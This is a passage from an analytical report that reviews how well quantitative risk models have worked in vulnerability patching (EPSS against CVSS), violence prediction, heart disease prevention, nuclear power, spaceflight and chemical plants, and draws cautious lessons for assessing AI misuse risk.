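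The team fitted the model to attacks recorded up to October 2022, then scored about 192,000 vulnerabilities on 1 December and tracked which ones attackers tried to exploit that month. They compared patching rules on three measures. *Effort* is the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule says to patch. *Efficiency* is the share of those vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit. *Coverage* is the share of attacked vulnerabilities that the rule says to patch.

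| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything with CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Patch the same number, highest EPSS first | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| Patch everything with EPSS of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Patch everything an attacker can exploit without an account | about 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Patch only the US government's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

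A company with 1,000 open vulnerabilities, in the same mix as the whole catalogue, can expect attackers to try to exploit about 40 of them. If it has enough staff to patch 150 this month, it will fix about 6 of those 40 by patching at random, 9 to 13 by following CVSS, and 36 by following EPSS. The CVSS result is a range because the published efficiency and coverage figures for CVSS do not quite agree.

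The usual advice to patch every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more covers 82% of those attacked, but this company would have to patch 581 vulnerabilities, which would take almost four months. Using EPSS, it could get the same coverage by patching 73.

### What the comparison proves

This is a large difference in accuracy, but the test favors EPSS because CVSS measures severity and was not designed to predict attacks. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. The result shows that severity is a poor substitute for likelihood, but the test did not measure how well experienced security staff can predict which flaws attackers will use next.

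The government's list contains no probabilities, only flaws that officials believe attackers have already used. It is so short that its coverage is tiny, but more than half of its entries came under attack again within the month. Much of EPSS's advantage therefore seems to come from having up-to-date information about attackers. A qualitative assessor could also use that information, but could not read it for 192,000 flaws every morning.

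EPSS is also well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities closely matched how often attacks followed. Its Brier score was 0.016, less than half the 0.04 that would result from giving every flaw the average probability of about 4%. Even that baseline score is low because attacks are rare.

Jacobs and Romanosky founded the group that develops EPSS, so this was the developers' own test, and the figures for later versions also come from the developers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported in March 2025 that patching by EPSS took about an eighth of the effort of the "CVSS 7 or more" rule for the same coverage. It also reported that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years, so even a model with thousands of new outcomes a month needs refitting. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5, due for release in June 2026, scored 0.633 and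 version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Outsiders can only partly check these claims. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a study of several vulnerability scoring systems, notes that FIRST does not share the data, model or code behind EPSS. But anyone can download the daily scores and compare them with attacks they observe. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) accepts published findings that EPSS clearly beats CVSS for setting priorities, but warns that EPSS still produces false alarms and misses.

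### What EPSS leaves out

It is less certain that EPSS improves allocation than that it predicts well. The developers count any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world, including failed attempts and attacks on machines that don't have the flaw, so the 36 flaws in the example don't necessarily represent 36 break-ins avoided. Jacobs and colleagues compared lists of flaws to patch but did not measure whether companies that used the better list suffered fewer breaches.

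The attack records come mostly from sensors on public-facing networks, which detect only the attacks they have been programmed to recognise. These sensors are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. If spies exploit a flaw and no sensor recognises the attack, EPSS may give the flaw a low score, and that score will count as correct in the accuracy test because the developers take their test outcomes from the same sensors. Version 4 added evidence from malware and from individual computers, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

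EPSS scores also exclude the damage an attack would do and a company's own defences. Suppose EPSS gives 40% to a flaw in the software that runs a company's meeting-room screens and 5% to one in its payroll server. An attack on the screens would cost $1,000, and one on the payroll server would cost $500,000. If the company's own chance of being hit is proportional to the EPSS score, the expected loss from the payroll flaw is more than 60 times as large, but a team that patches in order of EPSS will fix the screens first. CVSS includes a rough grade for impact, so a team might do better by using both scores, and better still by estimating what each of its machines is worth.

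### Predicting violence

Psychologists, nurses and probation officers often have to judge whether a patient or offender will become violent. Some rely on unaided judgement after reading the file and perhaps interviewing the person. Others use an actuarial instrument such as the Static-99, which adds up points for fixed risk factors and converts the total into a probability using records of earlier offenders.

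Structured professional judgement combines features of both. With a tool such as the HCR-20, the assessor considers how each of a list of risk factors that research has linked to violence applies to the person, then chooses an overall rating such as "high". The assessor splits the question into parts but uses neither probabilities nor a formula to reach the rating. Of the methods used in these three fields, structured professional judgement is the closest equivalent to a well-organised qualitative assessment of AI risk.

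Both kinds of tool have a better record than unaided judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies that compared tools directly with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better. The advantage held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This is stronger evidence than the general reviews comparing formulas with experts, because it concerns judgements of danger specifically.

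Actuarial instruments, however, do not seem to predict better than structured professional judgement. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises several large reviews. One covered 113 studies of structured judgement and found it about as accurate as actuarial instruments, especially when researchers used the assessor's final rating instead of adding up the items. Another, with 73 samples and 24,827 people, found that the type of instrument made no significant difference.

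This may be the field's most useful result for AI risk. It suggests that much of the improvement over unaided judgement comes from making assessors consider the right factors every time, and that a formula adds little once they do. But researchers chose those factors using decades of recorded outcomes, and no such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks.

### What a "high risk" label is worth

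The review of 73 samples also shows the limits of the better tools. Among people assessed with tools for violent offending, 41% of those classed as high risk went on to offend violently, compared with 9% of those classed as low risk. If assessors classed 300 of 1,000 people as high risk and 700 as low risk, these rates imply that 123 people in the high-risk group and 63 in the low-risk group would offend violently. A court that detained the whole high-risk group would stop about two thirds of the people who would otherwise offend violently, but it would also detain 177 people who would not.

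*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues that it is an oversimplification to call modern instruments more accurate than clinicians. It notes that false alarms did most to discredit clinicians' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison is a fair warning to judges, but it doesn't show that the instruments are no better than clinicians, because the share of false alarms also depends on how common violence is in the group. If only one person in fifty will become violent, most alarms from even an excellent test will be false. This problem would be worse for predictions of rare AI catastrophes.

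Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. Palo Alto University's article gives the example of a score that meant a 40% chance of violence among the offenders used to develop the tool. The same score may not mean 40% in a place with closer supervision, better treatment or less violence to begin with, even if the tool still ranks people correctly there.

The same article reports that studies by a tool's designers found about twice the predictive accuracy that independent studies did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. This is a good reason to be cautious about the EPSS developers' figures and any future tests that the builders of AI risk models run on their own work.

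### Whether the tools reduced violence

In their 2018 review, *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson examined 73 studies of what professionals did after using a risk assessment tool and what happened to the people they assessed. They judged the evidence insufficient to conclude that the tools reduce violence or offending.

Three of the studies randomly assigned hospital wards or care teams to use a tool or to continue without one. Two found fewer aggressive incidents with the tool, and the other found no significant difference. The staff who made the assessments also recorded the violence, which could have biased all three. Nine other studies did not use random assignment, and most of them compared results before and after an agency introduced a tool. Violence or offending fell in two of the nine and did not change overall in six,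 and results were mixed in one.

Staff often completed the assessment and then made little use of it. Researchers who observed 69 meetings between probation officers and offenders saw an officer use the tool to plan the case only once. In another study, professionals mentioned the assessment in 8% of their plans. Staff reported more use in surveys. In one study, 80% to 90% of youth probation officers said they used the tools in decisions about services and supervision.

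Some staff followed the overall rating, and people with high scores usually received closer supervision or more services. But only two of the 36 studies on this question had a comparison group without a tool, and staff may well watch dangerous people more closely even without one. One of the two found that jails using a tool moved more of their low-risk prisoners to halfway houses than a jail without one, so staff can also use scores to free up resources.

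Staff were worse at acting on the specific problems that a tool identified, such as drug use or trouble at school. In seven of 17 studies, offenders got help with fewer than half of these problems. In one study, clinicians described young people's needs clearly in reports to probation officers, but the officers provided services for only 31% of those needs. Sometimes the right service did not exist. *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending* (2020) likewise attributes the tools' disappointing results to agencies' difficulty introducing them and to a lack of follow-through.

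Instructions on how to respond to scores may help explain why some trials succeeded. In one successful trial, nurses on psychiatric wards scored each patient on a short checklist. A score above 7 came with a list of preventive measures, such as relaxation exercises or one-to-one observation, and for a score above 10 the hospital encouraged nurses to consult a wider team. Aggression fell on the wards that used the checklist, although they had started with more of it than the other wards. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the instructions, but other studies give some evidence that instructions help. In two of three studies, adding guidelines on how to respond to a tool's results improved how staff managed risk. In one group of probation offices, scores began to predict officers' decisions only after managers had introduced policies on using them.

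None of this favours a return to unaided judgement. Viljoen and her co-authors found no evidence that unstructured assessment reduces violence either. They compare the tools to a test for depression, which is not expected to cure the patient.

### Heart disease: more prescriptions, no measurable drop in heart attacks

Cardiovascular risk scores estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke, usually over ten years, from factors such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Doctors use them to decide who should take preventive drugs, especially statins, which lower cholesterol.

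Such scores are unusually useful for deciding whom to treat. *Cardiovascular Prevention* explains that people at higher absolute risk generally gain more from treatment. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, doctors must treat 20 people to prevent one heart attack or stroke if their risk is 20%, and 100 if their risk is 4%. Because the drug costs the same for each patient, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit per pound spent. This doesn't hold when safeguards differ in cost and effect, as they do for software flaws and AI misuse.

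*Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Karmali, Persell and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, examined whether giving doctors or patients these scores helps. It covered 41 trials, with 194,035 participants in total, that compared the systematic use of a score with usual care.

| Outcome | With a risk score | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New or stronger cholesterol drugs, higher-risk people | 15.7% | 10.7% |
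| New or stronger blood-pressure drugs, higher-risk people | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| Heart attack or stroke | 5.4% | 5.3% |

The scores changed treatment in the intended direction. Systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) was about 3 points lower with a score, and cholesterol fell slightly. Heart attacks and strokes did not measurably decline. The reviewers rated all of this evidence as low-quality.

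The result for heart attacks and strokes is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only three trials, with 99,070 people in total, reported these events. Karmali et al. report that the researchers who ran two of these trials said they had too few events to detect an effect, and the third trial enrolled people with HIV in Switzerland. Most of the 41 trials also combined the score with something else, such as leaflets, counselling or reminders, so the score alone may not explain the extra prescriptions. Some patients in the comparison groups may have benefited from the scores too, because several trials did not keep the groups fully apart.

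A small change in treatment could also have prevented some heart attacks, but too few for the trials to detect. Among 1,000 people who each have a 15% chance of a heart attack or stroke, about 150 would have one. If the score leads doctors to start or strengthen cholesterol treatment for 50 more of them, and the treatment cuts risk by a quarter, it prevents about two events. The total falls from 150 to 148, or by a little over 1%. The trial results were compatible with anything from a 5% fall to an 8% rise. They rule out a large benefit from the way doctors used the scores, but not the modest one that the extra prescriptions should have produced.

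Other reviews have not settled the question. *Systematic versus opportunistic risk assessment for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Dyakova, Shantikumar and colleagues, 2016) found, in limited data, that inviting people for assessment instead of waiting for them to see a doctor had no statistically significant effect on clinical outcomes. The 2021 review *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* covers trials in which participants learned their "heart age", the age of a typical person with their level of risk. Combined with counselling or similar support, this information improved cholesterol or overall risk for up to a year in four of five trials. At least three of those five trials are also in the Cochrane review, so the five add little new evidence.

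A newer trial in Estonia ties treatment directly to the score, which avoids the problem of doctors seeing a score and doing nothing. Its protocol, *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention*, describes 2,700 people with a high genetic risk of heart disease. Half receive a statin and half standard care, and the researchers will count heart attacks, strokes and deaths over five years. Because everyone in the trial has a high score, it will show whether treating such people helps, but not whether the score chooses patients better than a doctor would.

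### From a better prediction to less harm

Researchers could test these predictions because there were many cases and the definitions changed little. A stroke in an old medical record is the same kind of event as a stroke today. EPSS predictions can be checked after a month. Predictions of reoffending and heart disease take years to check, but analysts can start from existing records. Among AI-related harms, ransomware comes closest to meeting these conditions, while engineered pandemics and loss of control meet none of them.

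However accurate a risk score is, someone still has to decide how much risk justifies treatment. In 2014, for example, NICE, the body that sets treatment guidelines for England, lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which it recommends statins from 20% to 10%. Pate, Emsley and van Staa (2020), in *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*, note that this made 4.5 million more people eligible.

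The people with the authority to act must then use the prediction. Finnikin, Willis and colleagues (2021), in *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention*, describe British doctors' use of risk estimates as suboptimal, although prescribing is supposed to depend on them. AI developers have an advantage because their safety frameworks already specify which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. The experience of probation offices suggests that if a developer adds a numerical risk estimate but attaches no action to it, staff will file the number and carry on as before.

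## The record of risk analysis in nuclear power, spaceflight and chemical plants

Heart attacks and attacks on software happen often enough for analysts to fit formulas to them. Engineers who assess reactors and spacecraft have had to estimate the chance of disasters that had rarely or never happened. Their task is closer to assessing the risk of AI-assisted pandemics. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, calculates the probability of an accident from the chains of smaller failures that could cause it. SaferAI cites the nuclear industry's adoption of this method as a precedent for AI.

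The history of nuclear power, spaceflight and chemical plants provides much stronger evidence that risk calculations revealed neglected hazards than that the calculated probabilities were accurate or that the calculations improved safety.

### Reactor safety before probabilities

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged reactor safety mostly without numbers. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand certain "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a major cooling pipe. Engineers used their judgement to decide which accidents were credible.

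*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes several failed attempts to improve estimates of reactor risk. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed tracing the small malfunctions that could add up to a disaster and combining their probabilities. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields.

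In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Commission recognised that these numbers were far too optimistic and did not publish the study they were meant for.

### Event trees and fault trees

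The method that eventually succeeded uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts have failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, so they can use these diagrams to estimate the probability of a system failure that has never happened.

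Suppose a reactor's coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Two emergency pumps can each cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, and a pipe break damages the core once in 10 million reactor-years.

If the same maintenance error also disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, so core damage becomes eleven times as likely. Engineers call the failure of both pumps from a single cause a common-cause failure.

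### The rise and partial withdrawal of WASH-1400

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began the first full risk assessment of nuclear power plants, known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for at least one melt among the 100 American reactors expected by 1980.

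The executive summary presented these findings as reassuring. It said, for example, that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in an accident as a meteorite was to kill that many in an American town. The study estimated that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five, although the team had examined only two reactors in detail.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that their margins of error were greatly understated. Its reasons included sparse data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error.

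In January 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still supported wider use of the method. In accompanying instructions, it allowed staff to use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not to estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail unless they had adequate data.

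The NRC thus kept the method for setting priorities but rejected its overall risk estimate. Lewis had wanted this too. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that the group had recommended using the method to direct research and regulation towards the places "where the weaknesses really are".

### Did the study foresee Three Mile Island?

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a cooling pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down and a relief valve opened, but it stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

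The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of WASH-1400. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* goes further and credits WASH-1400 with "prophetically identifying" the weaknesses that led to the accident.

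The first description is fair, but the second is too generous. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and WASH-1400 showed them that small leaks mattered more than they had thought. But as Bartel points out, the study did not include a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. It also analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer, with a different type of steam generator.

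People who used no probabilities had described the danger more precisely. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the core could have been damaged if the plant had been running at full power. An NRC official separately warned that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. Before the Three Mile Island accident, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what to do.

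The risk model had identified the general type of accident, and a review of an earlier incident had identified the specific error. Neither warning changed what the operators did. Probation officers, similarly, often filed a risk assessment and then ignored it.

The accident is also weak evidence that the study's estimate was too low, though a single accident cannot show by how much. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, and at the upper end of its range, about 10%.

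### Predicted and observed accidents

By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had run for 15,247 reactor-years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage by then, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs had calculated rates of one per 1.4 million, 2 million and 10 million reactor-years. If the true rate for every reactor had been one per 2 million, the expected number of accidents by the end of 2012 would have been 0.008.

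Raju starts by assuming that all accident rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the accident record. Even if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident, the resulting probability that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower is only 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The results are similarly extreme after allowing for steady improvements in safety and for differences between regions.

The accident record is strong evidence against applying such figures to the reactors that produced it, but weaker evidence about the new designs, because most of the accidents happened in much older reactors. If a new design removes the main causes of earlier accidents, its risk could be far below the historical average, but 15,000 reactor-years of experience is too little to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 10 million.

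A fairer test uses calculations for plants already operating. NRC staff collected estimates, most from 2008 or later, for 61 American reactors. The estimates range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000, the same as the WASH-1400 figure.

The table compares that median with the worldwide record. The count of eight reactors comes from Raju, and the others come from the NRC's summary of published studies.

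| What the researchers counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 reactors, including experimental ones | 1 in 1,300 | 15 times higher |
| 8 commercial reactors | 1 in 1,900 | 10 times higher |
| 6 reactors, without the doubtful cases | 1 in 2,600 | 8 times higher |
| 3 accidents, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |

The observed accident rate varies by a factor of about four depending on which accidents are counted. That matters a great deal for a prediction of 1 in 20,000 but hardly at all for one of 1 in 10 million. No authoritative public list of accidents exists, so *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructs one from published literature, and it warns that the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

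Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate how often major accidents would happen in a world with 400 reactors. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per year, there would be one every 25 years on average, compared with one every 2,500 years if the chance were 1 in a million.

### Whether old reactors can test new estimates

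George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, rejected such comparisons. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, but they differ in design, location and regulation, and operators and regulators make changes after each accident. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), Apostolakis uses the assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the problem. Four assassinations in 211 years give a risk of 1.9% a year, which is 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying on the job. Nobody would use that figure for a modern president, who has far better protection than Lincoln had.

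Apostolakis also imagines an astronaut preparing for a mission after five similar ones, one of which failed. The average is one failure in five regardless of which mission failed. But if the first failed and the next four succeeded, the engineers may have fixed the problem, whereas they may not have if the fifth failed.

The objection is sound, especially when researchers choose a group of reactors after an accident. One estimate in the NRC's list covers only reactors with the same two types of containment as those at Fukushima. It counts three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or about one per 630 reactor-years. But one tsunami caused all three, and any group chosen to closely match the reactors in the latest disaster will look dangerous. Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* also discusses whether accidents at one site count as independent.

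But if every accident leads to changes that make the old record irrelevant, no accident can count against the current estimate. Apostolakis and the NRC staff reply that probabilistic risk assessments describe the current state of knowledge rather than predict the future. This is only a partial defence, because the NRC also compares the calculated rates with numerical safety goals, and for that purpose a rate ten times too low is a serious error.

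Restricting the comparison to the United States removes some of the differences between reactors but leaves too little data to distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too low. American plants had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be about two, so a single accident would not be surprising at either rate.

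### What the Fukushima estimate left out

Before the 2011 disaster, the Japanese company TEPCO calculated a core-damage rate for its Fukushima plants of about 1 in a million per reactor-year at full power, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to an American study of the accident. The calculation covered only failures inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. It also treated each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor that lost power could draw it from its neighbour.

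The tsunami violated all of these assumptions at once. Raju notes that it disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. As in the two-pump example, treating the failures as independent makes them look far too unlikely. If each generator had independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

TEPCO's figure may have been a reasonable estimate of the risk from internal failures. But it covered only part of the risk, so a reader who compared it with a safety goal for all core damage would have underestimated the total.

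Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese engineers had assessed tsunamis with a method that used no probabilities, and they were not prepared for the one that hit the plant. The accident therefore does not show that judgement without probabilities works better. In 2003 the regulator had also let plant operators decide whether to carry out probabilistic assessments.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, thinks more quantification could have helped. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), she describes a study that used records of the area's earthquakes going back to the year 840 to calculate how likely such an accident was, both at a constant rate of earthquakes and at the rising rate that the records suggest. These estimates could have influenced where the company built the plant or how it protected the site. But the study appeared after the disaster, when it was obvious which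 hazard to examine.

### Neglected hazards and safer plants

The best evidence for risk modelling in nuclear power is the set of hazards that received higher priority because of it. Apostolakis credits WASH-1400 with showing the importance of small leaks, human error and supporting systems. Assessments of the Zion and Indian Point plants in the United States then drew attention to fires and earthquakes, and a French assessment did the same for accidents while a reactor is shut down or at low power. The Indian Point work also showed that neighbouring reactors of similar design could have different main risks, a difference that a general list of credible accidents would miss.

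These discoveries support the method, but they also show that its earlier totals were incomplete. WASH-1400, for instance, considered only reactors at full power, so it left out the shutdown accidents that the French study later found important. AI risk models could develop in the same way, and their first totals would then be among their least reliable results.

WASH-1400 also found that some familiar hazards contributed less to the risk than engineers had believed, including the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety design. Such findings help regulators allocate safeguards because they need to know where they can spend less as well as where to spend more.

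In 1975, WASH-1400 identified the complete loss of electrical power at a plant as an important route to a meltdown, but according to Bartel the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The rule may well have made reactors safer, but the absence of a meltdown can't show which precaution prevented one.

According to NRC staff, calculated core-damage rates have generally fallen since the first plant-by-plant assessments after Three Mile Island. The staff attribute part of the fall to physical improvements, many of them identified through the assessments. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the same kind of model used to identify the improvements. Better modelling also changed some of the estimates without making any plant safer, and it raised a few of them.

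Reforms other than risk modeling also affected nuclear safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC overhauled operator training, staffing and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own safety institute. No group of plants made all these changes without also using probabilistic assessment, so nobody can isolate the assessment's effect.

The NRC uses risk estimates most carefully when it compares options. When a plant wants to change its equipment or procedures, analysts calculate the core-damage rate before and after. The NRC treats an increase of 1 in a million per reactor-year as small. Both figures come from the same model, so many of its errors partly cancel in the difference. Omitting tsunamis from the model has little effect on a comparison between two pumps, but it would ruin a comparison between a pump and a sea wall because the model would leave out the sea wall's main benefit.

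Paté-Cornell argues more broadly that qualitative analysis gives no rational basis for comparing risks and generally ignores how failures depend on one another, whereas a quantitative model lets managers rank measures by cost-effectiveness. The argument about ranking is persuasive, because a manager can't calculate cost-effectiveness from a rating such as "moderate". The argument about dependence is only partly right. A fault tree can include common causes, but the 1960s contractor and TEPCO both produced numbers that missed them. An experienced engineer can notice such a dependence without a model by asking what would happen if the whole basement flooded.

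### The Space Shuttle

Bartel recounts that NASA used fault trees in the 1960s but began to abandon them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. For the Space Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on qualitative lists of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said around 1 in 100, while management said 1 in 100,000. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if management's estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

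Both groups gave numerical estimates, so this was not a case of quantification overcoming complacency, although it is sometimes told that way. The engineers' estimates were direct forecasts by people who knew the hardware, not the output of a risk model. The episode shows how far an organisation's official probability can differ from what its own specialists believe. An AI developer could check for such a gap by asking its staff for anonymous estimates.

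NASA retrospectively applied probabilistic risk assessment to the whole programme and estimated that the chance of losing the shuttle was about 1 in 9 on the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. If so, even the engineers had been too optimistic at first, and safety improved greatly in a way that the average of 1 in 68 does not show. But the analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost, so the estimates do not test how well the method would have predicted the losses.

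One of the few risk models designed to guide spending covered the space shuttle's heat shield. After the Challenger accident, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the roughly 25,000 tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return to Earth, finishing the study in 1990. For each area of the surface, they estimated the probability that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, and that heat would then burn through the skin, as well as how vital the equipment underneath was.

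About 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the estimated risk. On average, a tile in that group therefore carried more than 30 times as much risk as one outside it, and time spent inspecting it was that much more valuable if every tile took equally long to inspect. The riskiest tiles were not always in the hottest places, so a technician who judged by temperature alone would have chosen some of the wrong ones.

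Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended concentrating maintenance on the critical tiles. They also advised improving the insulation on the external fuel tank and the booster rockets, because pieces that broke off could hit the heat shield. NASA followed some of the maintenance advice, but foam kept falling from the tank. In 2003 a piece struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage caused the shuttle to break up as it returned to Earth 16 days later.

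The Columbia accident supports the recommendation about insulation more than it supports the model's numbers. The foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which was not one of the tiles in the study. Better care of the critical tiles would therefore not have saved the crew, but less debris from the tank might have. NASA's engineers already knew from inspections that foam often hit the shuttle. The model linked those strikes to the loss of the vehicle, which gave a reason to spend money on the problem.

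### Several teams, one chemical plant

Nobody knows the true accident rate of a particular chemical plant, but researchers can check whether different analysts reach the same estimate. The European Commission's research centre tested this between 1988 and 1990 by having 11 teams analyse the same ammonia plant. In a second exercise about ten years later, called ASSURANCE, seven teams analysed a storage site for ammonia, a toxic gas. All seven teams had professional experience and received the same description of the site.

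The results varied widely in both exercises. In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The teams had chosen different failure data and made different assumptions, such as how quickly operators would stop a leak. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

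Despite this spread, the method can still help set priorities within one plant, because a team whose estimates are all wrong by a similar factor will still rank the plant's risks correctly. The spread is a bigger problem when a company compares figures that different teams produced for different plants. The exercises don't show that numbers are less consistent than words, because seven teams might all call a leak "unlikely" while meaning frequencies a thousandfold apart.

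A regulator can make such estimates agree by prescribing the failure rates and software, but if the prescribed rates are wrong, every analyst will make the same mistake. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers reviewed the research in 2017 and found no consensus on how to validate quantitative risk analysis. Until there is one, whether a plant or an AI model falls below a numerical risk limit may depend on which team does the calculation.

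## Risk models for attackers who adapt

Most published AI risk models concern misuse. Unlike pump failures in a reactor, misuse involves people who can look at the defences and change their plans. If a regulator protects one target, some attackers will move to another. The probability of each attack therefore depends on how the regulator allocates safeguards, even though that probability is supposed to guide the allocation. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, so they leave this reaction out.

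### How protecting one target moves the attack

Suppose that once a year, criminals attack either a bank or a retailer. An attack causes $100 million of damage at the bank or $80 million at the retailer, and three quarters of past attacks hit the bank, so the expected loss is $95 million a year. A regulator has a fixed budget for protecting the two companies. Spending all of it on one company cuts the damage from an attack there by 80%, and spending part of it cuts the damage proportionally less.

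In a model with fixed attack probabilities, protecting the bank reduces the expected loss most. The loss would fall by $60 million, to 0.75 × $20 million + 0.25 × $80 million, or $35 million. But the criminals would then have good reason to attack the retailer instead. If they all do, the loss is $80 million and three quarters of the predicted saving disappears.

| How the regulator spends the budget | Saving if attackers don't react | Saving if all attackers choose the costlier target |
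|---|---|---|
| All on the bank | $60 million | $15 million |
| Half on each | $38 million | $35 million |
| 58% on the bank, 42% on the retailer | $42 million | $42 million |

The 58/42 split makes an attack cost about $53 million at either company, so the saving is the same whichever one criminals attack. The regulator can find this split without knowing the attack probabilities. Protecting only the bank saves more if few of the criminals who would have attacked it switch to the other company, but saves less once about 40% do. Records of attacks from before the defences changed do not show how many will switch.

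AI developers face the same problem when their safeguards send attackers to a rival's system.

### The American bioterrorism assessment

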